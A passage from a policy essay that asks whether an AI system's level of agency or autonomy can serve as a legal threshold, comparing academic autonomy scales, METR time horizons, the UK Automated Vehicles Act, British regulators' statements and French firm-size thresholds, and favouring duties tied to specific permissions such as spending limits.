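The Act doesn't define any levels, although the phrase suggests a scale. According to its introductory recitals, an AI system needs only some degree of independence from human involvement. All three products meet that condition, including the chatbot, since nobody chooses its words for it. The Act's heavier duties mostly depend on other things, such as whether an employer uses the system to rank job applicants. The word "varying" mainly stops a developer from arguing that people supervise its product too closely for it to count as AI.

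### What the user does and what the system can do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more detailed test. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability.

Their running example is a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, tools and request are the same at every level. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports when asked. One level up, they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At the middle level, the agent leads. The user can pause it or comment on its plan, but may have no way to take control.

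Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but can use only a calculator, has high autonomy and little agency, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and little autonomy.

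Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn this second property into a scale of its own. They also call it agency, but it covers only what a system can perceive and affect, so "power to act" is a clearer name. The two scales are independent, and a system can be at different levels on each:

| Level | Autonomy: the user's role | Power to act: the most the system can do |
|---|---|---|
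| 1 | Operator, who commands each subtask | Write from material the user supplies |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work | Use safe local tools, such as code in a sealed environment |
| 3 | Consultant, who comments on the agent's plan | Read outside sources without changing them |
| 4 | Approver, who signs off consequential actions | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
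| 5 | Observer, who watches and can step in | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

The shopping agent is at level 5 on both scales. The chatbot is at level 1 on both, although it may not belong on the autonomy scale, because Feng and colleagues count something as an AI agent only if it acts in an environment.

The coding agent is harder to grade because the scale combines two questions, who makes the plan and who permits the steps, and the agent grades high on the first and low on the second. It works out the whole repair, whereas level 1 users do their own long-term planning. But the programmer approves every command, and Feng and colleagues say that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and that level 1 agents may suggest actions but can't execute them without approval. Level 4 users also approve actions, but only consequential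 ones, so that level doesn't fit either.

Two more details would matter to anyone who copied these levels into a statute. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. A shopping agent whose purchases a second AI agent approved could therefore be at level 4 with no person involved. The levels also describe a product's design, not how people use it. A programmer who has approved two hundred harmless commands may start clicking "yes" without reading them. She would then have less influence over the agent than an attentive observer, even though the product's level would be the same.

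On Safin and Balta's scale, the coding agent's level depends on its permissions. If it can run code only in a sealed environment, it is at level 2. If it can edit a draft that colleagues will review, it is at level 4, and if it can change a company's live database, it may be at level 5. The programmer's approval doesn't affect the level, because it doesn't change whether someone can undo the action.

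They argue that designers should set the two levels together. When an agent works with less supervision, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so it should have less power to make serious ones. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries can safely work alone because it can't alter any official record. An agent that updates such records can be acceptable too, if an official triggers every update.

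Safin and Balta also distinguish two kinds of pause that a law might treat as the same. A *checkpoint* always stops the agent at a fixed step. With *escalation*, the agent stops only when it judges that it shouldn't continue alone, for example because its instructions conflict. An auditor can confirm from the design that a checkpoint exists, but to rely on escalation would have to know how well the agent recognizes its own limits.

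Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers know what level an agent operates at. They want evaluators to measure autonomy separately from capability by having a user work alongside the agent on test tasks. Most existing benchmarks involve no user and measure only whether the agent finishes the task.

### Profiles with several dimensions

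Philosophers usually have a broader idea of agency than whether a user clicks "approve". Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a profile with five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: the system seeks out certain states of affairs and restores them after a disturbance.
- *Autonomy*: it can start acting by itself and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
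- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another, over a long period.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's account probably involves being able to reflect on them.

A chatbot without tools has an uneven agency profile. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sophisticated language model is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately, so it has some goal-directedness. It may also plan well. But it lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because it acts only when prompted and can only output text.

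The coding agent has low efficacy. It changes files itself, but a person supervises it. It also waits for a bug report before doing anything, so it has little or no autonomy in Dung's sense, even if its user then lets it run for a week. The shopping agent starts its own purchases, which gives it at least minimal autonomy, and its efficacy is much higher because groceries arrive without its owner doing anything. (Other people still have to pack and deliver them, but that is equally true when a person shops online.)

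Autonomy in Dung's sense is quite different from the property that Feng and colleagues measure. A simple program that orders printer paper whenever fewer than five packs remain is at level 5 on their scale, because its user only observes. Dung would say it has very little autonomy, because its designer fixed everything it does and it never learns. A cat, which develops new preferences over its lifetime, is highly autonomous in his sense.

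Dung's account, like others with several dimensions, doesn't rank all systems in one order, which a single cutoff would require. The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook surveyed several disciplines and arrived at eight dimensions. Dung's and Crook's lists both include autonomy and goal-directedness. Crook adds embodiment, flexibility, learning and structural coherence (how well a system's parts work together), among others, but has no separate dimension for impact on the world.

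Crook's main example is a video recommender that tries to maximize watch time. It scores highly on goal-directedness and structural coherence but very poorly on embodiment and on reflecting on its goals. Crook thinks this combination is dangerous because people recognize agents partly by their bodies and self-started movement. They may not notice that a recommender is pursuing a goal that conflicts with their own, such as getting to bed on time.

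Embodiment belongs on the list for that purpose. It would be misleading in a law about purchases, because a shopping agent has no body and can still empty a bank account. Each list suits the question its author wanted to answer, and a legislator who adopted either list would also be adopting that question.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's score, called its *time horizon*, is the length of task that it completes half the time. This length is measured in the person's time, not the model's, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours might finish a 27-hour task in twenty minutes.

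In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the number of months until the best public models reach a horizon of *H* hours is

3.6 × log₂(*H*/27)

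Suppose a bill applied to any system with a horizon above 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time human work. Going from 27 hours to 100 takes 1.9 doublings, or about seven months, so the leading models would pass the cutoff in June 2027. A bill introduced in January might cover no public model when it was introduced and all the leading ones before it took effect. If the doubling time lengthened to five months, the leading models would pass the cutoff in September.

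A higher cutoff would not delay this for long, because doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. A cutoff of 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year, would last until about June 2028. To keep up with the best models, the cutoff would have to rise about tenfold a year, compared with fourfold for a compute threshold.

A time horizon has an advantage over compute because it measures ability directly, so a fixed cutoff keeps catching the same ability even as training methods improve. If a system that can do 100 hours of skilled work is dangerous regardless of what its competitors can do, then the law is working as intended when every leading model exceeds the cutoff.

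However, the measurement gets harder as models improve. To time a 100-hour task, METR would have to pay several people for weeks of work, and it would need many such tasks. The latest version includes tasks whose length METR estimated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. When models graded philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. A model might pass a statutory cutoff on software tasks but fall well below it on work that requires judgment, so a statute that set a single horizon would need to specify the kind of task.

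The bigger problem is that a legislator can learn very little from a time horizon about supervision or power to act. METR has to give a model tools before the model can attempt most of these tasks, so the result describes the model in METR's test setup. If all three companies use the model with the 27-hour horizon, all three products get the same figure. The paper-ordering program would have a horizon of practically zero, although it spends money without anyone's approval.

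### Where the tests disagree

The tests sort the three products as follows:

| Test | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent with approvals | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's wording | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Feng and colleagues' autonomy level | 1, or not an agent | 1 or 4 | 5 |
| Safin and Balta's power to act | 1 | 2 to 5, depending on permissions | 5 |
| Dung's autonomy | None | Little or none | At least minimal |
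| Dung's efficacy | None | Low | High |
| METR's time horizon of the model | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |

The shopping agent ranks at or near the top on every test that separates the products, so it ranks above the chatbot, as most people would expect. The coding agent's rank depends on the test. A cutoff at level 4 on the power scale could cover it because of what it might do to a database, while a cutoff based on autonomy in Dung's sense would treat it almost like the chatbot.

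Small changes to the products can also reverse their order. Suppose the chatbot's developer upgrades to a better model and the shopping company keeps the old one. The chatbot now has the longer time horizon, but the other differences between the two products are unchanged. Or suppose the programmer changes one setting to turn off approvals. Her coding agent moves to level 5 on the autonomy scale, but its time horizon hasn't changed, and neither has its autonomy in Dung's sense, since it still waits for a bug report.

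These tests can disagree without any of them being wrong, just as a speedometer can be accurate in a car with poor brakes. But a bill that refers to a system's "level of agency" must specify the measure, because otherwise two competent officials could reach opposite results about the same coding agent.

### A difference in kind

Osmond and Jego think most of these scales start from the mistake of treating autonomy in an AI agent as "a level or a slider". They call the difference between a chatbot and an agent structural. A chatbot processes its input once and produces an answer, while an agent runs in a loop, deciding on a step, using a tool to take it, observing the result and deciding what to do next. They list the "levels-of-autonomy fallacy" among four errors that recur in the frameworks they surveyed.

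They also object to treating a model as an agent just because it is powerful. In their view, an enormous model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can write to a database is highly agentic. If they are right, compute and time horizons are poor guides to agency. A rule aimed only at the company that trained the model would also miss the agency a customer can add by downloading the model, building a loop around it and connecting it to live records.

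This test separates the chatbot from the other two products. It also comes closer than any of the scales to providing the natural boundary that earlier versions of the sorites argument lacked. Whether a program can execute its own next step is a yes-or-no fact about its code that an engineer can check.

But the structural difference doesn't remove the differences of degree. Some loops stop after two steps and others run for weeks, and some can reach only a scratch folder while others can reach a payroll system. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition of agentic AI requires "minimal human intervention" once someone has set the goal, and "minimal" is as vague as "semi-autonomous". A rule that depends on these differences still has to choose a number, just as a speed limit does even though a car either has an engine or doesn't.

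The loop test may also draw the boundary in a place that suits few laws. A user could copy each command from the chatbot into a terminal and paste back the result. The process would be much the same as with the coding agent, except that she would run the commands herself. The loop test separates these two arrangements, even though a person decides on every step in both, and groups the coding agent with a shopping agent that nobody supervises.

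Their criticism is stronger against definitions that set the threshold too high. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. The coding agent and the shopping agent would fall outside that definition if each works alone. Osmond and Jego warn that a law covering only the most advanced kinds of agent would create a safe harbor for simpler ones that already have tools and a loop. A legislator can accept that warning and still use levels, as long as the lowest regulated level includes every system that can take a harmful action.

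### Agency as something people attribute

A more radical objection is that none of these tests could measure agency, because agency isn't a property of a model. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

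Timaite and Castelle draw some of their evidence from language. Samoan speakers can mark the one who acts on something differently from the subject of a verb like "fall", which lets an anthropologist observe whom they treat as an agent. English speakers can more easily hide who did something. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which some people found a chatbot agentic and others didn't. The chatbot was the same kind of system for everyone, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

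They also worry, on political grounds, that a company that persuades the public its product is an agent may find it easier to blame the product when something goes wrong. Researchers who describe models as having "increasing agency" could help companies do this, even if they intend to warn people.

The political point is important, but it concerns how people use the word and doesn't show that the underlying facts can't be measured. An inspector can count how many purchases a shopping agent made last month without its owner's approval, and that count doesn't depend on how the owner thinks of the software. The objection is strongest against a test that claims to find agency inside a model, and much weaker against the five user roles, which already describe a relation between a system and a person. Timaite and Castelle concede that such levels are relational up to a point, though they reject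 the idea that a system could attain "full autonomy".

If agency is a status that people grant, a legislature could instead decide openly when to grant it, to which systems, and with what consequences for the companies behind them. Timaite and Castelle think their account supports regulatory "social licensing" of this kind. A British statute already does something similar for cars.

### The line for self-driving cars

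SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, a car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the car monitors the road in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car doesn't need anybody to take over, but it works only in the places and conditions it was designed for. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

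Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act doesn't use these levels, but its line falls roughly between levels 2 and 3. The line depends on whether a person has to watch, not on how well the car drives, so an excellent level 2 system is on the same side as ordinary cruise control.

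The government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act ties the government's safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. When an authorized car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. A company, which the Act calls the "authorized self-driving entity", is responsible for that instead. The user still has other duties, such as insuring the car, and loses the immunity if they don't respond in time when the car signals them to take over.

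The Act therefore combines a standard with something that works like a rule. Experts use judgment and evidence to decide whether a car model is safe enough to drive itself without anyone watching. After that, a police officer or a buyer only has to know whether the car is authorized. The Act also makes it a crime to market a car as self-driving without authorization, which partly addresses Timaite and Castelle's worry about companies that exaggerate what their products can do.

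A test based on authorization also covers users who fail to supervise the system. A driver who falls asleep in a level 2 car remains responsible because the car isn't authorized to drive alone. Lawmakers could treat the careless programmer the same way. If the developer sold the coding agent as a product that needs a person to read each command, the programmer's habit of clicking "yes" wouldn't make it autonomous.

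If lawmakers applied the Act's question about monitoring to the three products, only the shopping agent would clearly be autonomous. The chatbot's user reads its answers before anything happens, and the programmer sees each command before it runs. But driving is an unusually clear case, because everyone agrees on what the machine is doing and a person watching a car can grab the wheel, while someone watching a shopping agent may see only a receipt.

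### Responsibility without a cutoff

Four British regulators, responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, have taken another approach to personal AI agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), their joint statement from October on how existing law applies to these agents, says that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the business that deploys it. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from March, had already said that a system's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance".

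Richard Nevinson, an official at the data protection regulator, said more bluntly that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain in late November, the CMA (2026), which enforces consumer law, announced that Muse is subject to the same rules as any other product. Meta must not mislead customers about what Muse does, and its terms must be fair.

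Under the Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, a machine's autonomy changes who is responsible. A human driver is normally responsible for how a car moves, so the law needs a way to determine when the driver has stopped driving. A business that uses software to deal with its customers is already responsible for the result. Moving from a chatbot to an agent doesn't transfer that responsibility, so regulators can hold the business responsible without deciding which of the two it has. Under both approaches, the responsible party is a person or a company, not the machine.

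The comparison with driving is closer when the agent works for the consumer. If a household's shopping agent orders forty bags of cat litter, the shop has done nothing wrong, and somebody has to decide whether the household or the agent's provider should pay. A rule that excused the household from paying only when the agent acted without approval would have to define acting without approval, much as the 2024 Act has to define traveling autonomously.

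Firms that spoke to the DRCF opposed a "blunt, binary label" of agentic or not agentic. They wanted regulators to consider what a system does and how much autonomy it has, then set duties to fit the risk. An agent handling someone's savings, for example, might face stricter duties than one that organizes a calendar. This would replace a single cutoff with something closer to tiers or individual assessment, but regulators would still need a way to measure autonomy.

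The DRCF's March paper still recommends "clear thresholds" for when an agent must get a person's approval before going ahead. For the shopping agent, that could mean asking before any purchase above £50. The household could understand and check that rule, and nobody would need to work out how much agency the software has.

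## Checking whether the case for legal cutoffs carries over to AI agency

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is arbitrary, because 66 would serve almost as well. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, accept this in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, their response to a draft report on AI that California's governor had requested. They point out that most characteristics are continuous, and that in every other field "government goes on nonetheless".

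That is a good answer to someone who objects to all cutoffs, but it doesn't show that agency is suitable for one. Speed limits work partly because drivers can read a speedometer and police can check the speed with radar. A limit on how aggressively people may drive, on a scale from 1 to 10, would also divide a continuum, but drivers and police would often disagree about the score.

### Seven questions about a measure

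Weil and colleagues judge a measure by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly it tells people whether the law covers them, and how well it adapts as technology changes. The final version of the governor's report adds three practical tests. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, ask how early anyone can know the value, how easy it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. Age, blood alcohol, training compute and an overall level of agency compare as follows:

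| Question | Age | Blood alcohol | Training compute | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track the risk? | Fair: self-control rises with age but varies widely | Good: crash risk climbs steadily | Fair: a better guide to ability than to harm | Fair: much depends on what the system can reach |
| Is it hard to evade? | Good: nobody can change a birthday | Good: drivers lower it by drinking less | Fair: distillation gets around it | Poor: developers can redesign the product |
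| Is it clear to the people covered? | Good: they know their age | Fair: drivers can only estimate it | Good: developers budget for it | Poor: tests disagree about the same product |
| Does it adapt? | Good: little need | Good: little need | Poor: a fixed number soon dates | Fair: user roles last, but time horizons date within months |
| Can people know it early enough? | Good: from birth | Fair: only after drinking | Good: before training | Poor: it can change after release |
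| Is it easy to measure? | Good: subtract two dates | Good: a breath test takes minutes | Fair: to within 30 percent | Poor: there is no agreed unit |
| Can an outsider verify it? | Good: birth records | Good: police run the test | Fair: chip suppliers could, but don't | Fair: permissions are checkable, but attentive supervision isn't |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Weil and colleagues view compute more favorably than its ratings in the table suggest, because the models that use the most compute are generally the most capable and the most widely used. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical and, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute only as an initial filter.

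Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, since one serious weakness can ruin a measure that does well on everything else. Agency has several such weaknesses, and the most serious are that developers can design around a line, that the companies a law covers may be the only ones who know which side of the line their systems are on, and that a system can cross the line after its release.

### Stopping at 49 employees

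French law offers a well-studied example of how companies behave near a threshold they can avoid. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, and a health and safety committee. It must also have a profit-sharing plan and file more reports. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52.

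Garicano and colleagues explain this with a model in which each manager compares the profit from stopping at 49 employees with the profit from growing to the best larger size and paying for the extra duties. They estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor, less a fixed amount. At 50 employees, that is about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, and it rises with each further employee. A firm for which growth is barely worthwhile therefore goes straight from 49 to about 59 employees, so there are fewer firms just above the line.

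Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, later found a simpler explanation for much of the cluster: firms were understating their size. Employers report their own head counts on their tax returns, but payroll records list every employee. When the researchers recalculated firms' sizes from the payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that understated their size jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the point where understating it became useful. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one person, and firms with 51 to leave out two.

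The false figures seem to have helped firms avoid having works councils. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared number of employees passed 49, but there was almost no jump when the actual number reached 50. Unions and employees often have no other figure to rely on, and firms risk little by reporting a wrong one.

Garicano and colleagues had also checked payroll data and found a smaller jump but similar costs, because their estimate depends mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above the line. Askenazy and colleagues reply that such estimates assume firms above the line obey the law, which many don't. The economic cost of the French rule is therefore uncertain, but both studies find that firms respond to the line, either by staying small or by underreporting their size.

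AI developers could respond to a legal cutoff by making their systems safer or by manipulating the count. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any system that takes more than 200 actions between approvals. One developer might make its shopping agent ask the user for approval after every 199 actions. That would be a real improvement, just as it is when a driver stops after one beer to stay under the alcohol limit. Another might group ten purchases into one "bulk order" and count it as a single action, which would lower the agent's count without reducing how much it can spend. A third might report 199 actions when the true figure is 400.

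Legislators should therefore prefer a measure that developers can lower only by making the system safer. A daily limit on an agent's total spending meets this test better than a limit on its number of actions, because splitting or combining purchases doesn't change the total. A law can also ignore brief changes. Since 2019, some French duties have applied only to firms that exceed the threshold for five years in a row, so hiring extra staff for one busy season isn't enough to trigger them. Five years would be too long for software, but a regulator could look at a month of activity logs.

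### When companies decide whether the law covers them

New York City already has a law that depends on how far software replaces human judgment. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could use identical software but have different duties if one gives the score more weight.

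For that study, 155 student investigators searched for the documents that 391 employers would have to publish if the law covered them. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job applicants from 13. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that a recruiter's judgment counts for slightly more than the software's score. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that a missing report is not evidence of a violation.

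Official enforcement hasn't cleared this up. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 state audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

This is probably the closest existing precedent for a cutoff on autonomy, and it is discouraging. A company that sells an AI agent could likewise say that its customers supervise the agent closely, and an inspector would have to watch the customers at work to prove otherwise. But the problem arises largely because companies can exempt themselves without telling anyone. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software, including those that believe they are exempt, to file a short statement of how it uses the scores. An investigator could then test whether the statement is true.

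### New tools after release

A person's age and a model's training compute are settled by the time most legal duties begin, but an agent's abilities are not. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can change long after a company puts it on the market. Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. If a household gives its shopping agent access to a pension account, the risk rises sharply, but the agent's official purpose may stay the same.

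Even with identical permissions, an AI system can perform differently in different places. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have been a misleading guide to how the system would perform in a newsroom.

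Lawmakers could avoid this problem by basing duties on the developer instead of the system, as California and New York partly do with their revenue tests. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such laws may miss capable agents from small companies. Bommasani and colleagues have a similar worry about thresholds based on the number of employees, since some leading AI companies have few by ordinary standards.

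A better solution is to attach the duty to the permission, so that whoever connects an agent to a bank account or a live database would have to meet the requirements for that connection when they make it. The trigger has to be a real change, however. Osmond and Jego point out that most agents that seem to "learn" from experience run a fixed model that looks up stored text. A law that required a new assessment whenever an agent learned something might require one after every conversation, but not when a customer gave the agent the power to delete files.

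### Measuring the model or listing what the system may do

The most ambitious proposal for an agency cutoff would measure agency inside the model. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, divide agency into three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking for help, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They want to keep these separate from intelligence, which most tests of AI agents measure together with agency.

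Their method relies on the fact that a language model represents information as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers would run the model through many scenarios and train a simple statistical tool, a probe, to recognize the pattern that goes with, say, high persistence. A second probe would supply a direction in which to push the activations to make the model more or less persistent. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the model and *v* is that direction, the adjustment is

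*h* → *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the size of the push. An automatic controller would keep adjusting *α* until the first probe gave the desired reading. Boddy and Joseph call the result an "agency slider".

They argue that with such readings, regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and impose hard ceilings on agency, much like emission standards. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher readings. If the probes worked, they would answer several objections to agency as a legal measure, because agency would have a unit and a developer couldn't lower the reading just by rewriting its product description.

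But Boddy and Joseph report no trial of their plan and say it still needs testing across different fields and designs. None of their dimensions covers what a system has access to. A stubborn, persistent model that can only write text may be less dangerous than a compliant one with access to a payroll system, since the compliant one will also follow a thief's instructions. The readings might therefore be useful to an insurer, who can combine them with other information and never needs a cutoff, but they are a weak basis for a ceiling.

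Legislators can instead attach duties to specific things a system may do, such as spending money, running code or changing official records without a person's approval. Osmond and Jego recommend something similar. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between a model's output and the action that follows, and they want regulators to audit which functions a developer lets the model call and which outside services it can use.

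A rule that a shopping agent needs approval to spend more than £50 a day does well on the seven questions. Spending is itself one of the harms at issue, and the bank's records show whether the agent obeyed. Lawmakers would have to raise the figure for inflation but not for progress in AI. A developer could still evade the rule by asking for approval in a way that encourages people to click "yes" without reading.

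None of this requires a definition of an agent, and the EU AI Act doesn't have one. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), lawmakers defined an AI system by its functions so that they wouldn't have to keep updating the definition. That definition covers both chatbots and shopping agents, but we can use a list of permissions to tell them apart.

### Tiers, updates and a fallback

Permissions also divide naturally into tiers. An agent that only drafts emails might need only a label, one that sends them might have to keep a log, and one that makes payments might need a person's approval above a limit. Smaller steps between tiers give developers less reason to keep their agents just below a cutoff. Weil and colleagues recommend tiers for AI laws generally, along with exemptions that a company can earn later. For example, a company might be excused from some duties if its model has been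 in use for months without adding to the risk that worried legislators.

Any list of permissions will have gaps, because someone will connect agents to something legislators didn't think of. Utah's drunk-driving law handles the same problem by keeping its old ban on unsafe driving alongside its blood-alcohol limit. A law on agents could require anyone who deploys one to take reasonable care, whether or not the agent's permissions appear on the list. Courts would have to work out what reasonable care means, but only for the cases that the list misses.

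Somebody also has to revise the list. Weil and colleagues consider updating perhaps the most important part of an AI law, and note that the final draft of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, allowed almost no updates beyond adjustments for inflation. They discuss three worries about giving the job to an agency: sudden changes that companies can't plan for, officials who extend the law far beyond its purpose, and officials who don't know enough. Reviews on a fixed schedule address the first worry. The legislature can address the second with a purpose clause, which might limit updates to systems that materially increase a named risk. A bigger budget for expertise addresses the third.

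Bommasani and colleagues add that the regulator should be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. This matters more for AI agency than for alcohol. If developers learned to combine purchases into bulk orders, an official who could only lower the limit from 200 actions to 100 would have to keep lowering it. Switching to a limit on money spent would solve the problem.

### How much error each duty can tolerate

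Even a good list will put some systems on the wrong side of the line. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 10,000 AI systems with access to outside tools, and that 200 of them are dangerous. Its test flags 90 percent of the dangerous systems but also 10 percent of the harmless ones, so it catches 180 dangerous systems and 980 harmless ones. About 16 percent of the systems it flags are dangerous. The state could impose any of these duties on them:

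| Duty | Benefit per dangerous system | Cost per harmless system | Share that must be dangerous | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | +1,702 |
| Human approval of large actions | 60 | 6 | 9% | +4,920 |
| Ban | 100 | 50 | 33% | −31,000 |

The fourth column uses the same error-cost rule as the forklift permits, dividing the cost by the sum of the cost and the benefit. The test is good enough for registration and for human approval, but a ban based on it would do far more harm than good. A ban would break even with a better test. If the test wrongly flagged only 2 percent of harmless systems, a ban would produce a gain of 8,200, but human approval would produce 9,624. The ban does better than human approval only if the test wrongly flags fewer than about 1.7 percent of harmless systems.

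Real gains and losses are much harder to estimate, and a system that could cause a catastrophe would justify a much larger figure in the second column. But the duties would probably stay in the same order. Registering a harmless agent by mistake takes a company an afternoon, while having to withdraw one may put it out of business. Hard ceilings on agency would therefore rely on the least tested measure to impose the duty with the least room for error.

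Registration is also a sensible place to start because other duties depend on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed registering and identifying autonomous agents, and that she and Andrew Koh found that the systems needed to do this don't yet exist. Without these systems, a person may be unable to find out who was running an agent that emptied their account. Logs would be useful too, because regulators could learn from them which permissions lead to harm and draw later lines with better evidence. If there were too many agents to register individually, a state could register the companies and people who run them.

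Liability may not need an agency cutoff, because a court deciding whether a business took reasonable care can treat the autonomy of the business's software as one of the facts. Weil and colleagues think liability suits uncertain conditions, and that limiting it with safe harbors is risky before anyone knows which precautions work. Liability also covers the 20 dangerous systems that the state's test missed. Its main weakness is that it comes after the harm, when the company responsible may have no money left. Compulsory insurance would help, though Weil and colleagues see it as an addition to clear liability, not a replacement.

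How far liability law can avoid drawing a line between agents and other software depends on who is liable. Hadfield and Koh describe two possibilities. The law could tie every agent to a legally responsible human, so a court would need to know only whose agent it was. Or it could make the agent itself a legal person, with assets that a court can use to pay its victims. Legislators who chose personhood would have to draw the line to decide which systems qualify. Mistakes would be expensive, because a company might give a simple program legal personality and a small bank balance to protect its own money from claims.
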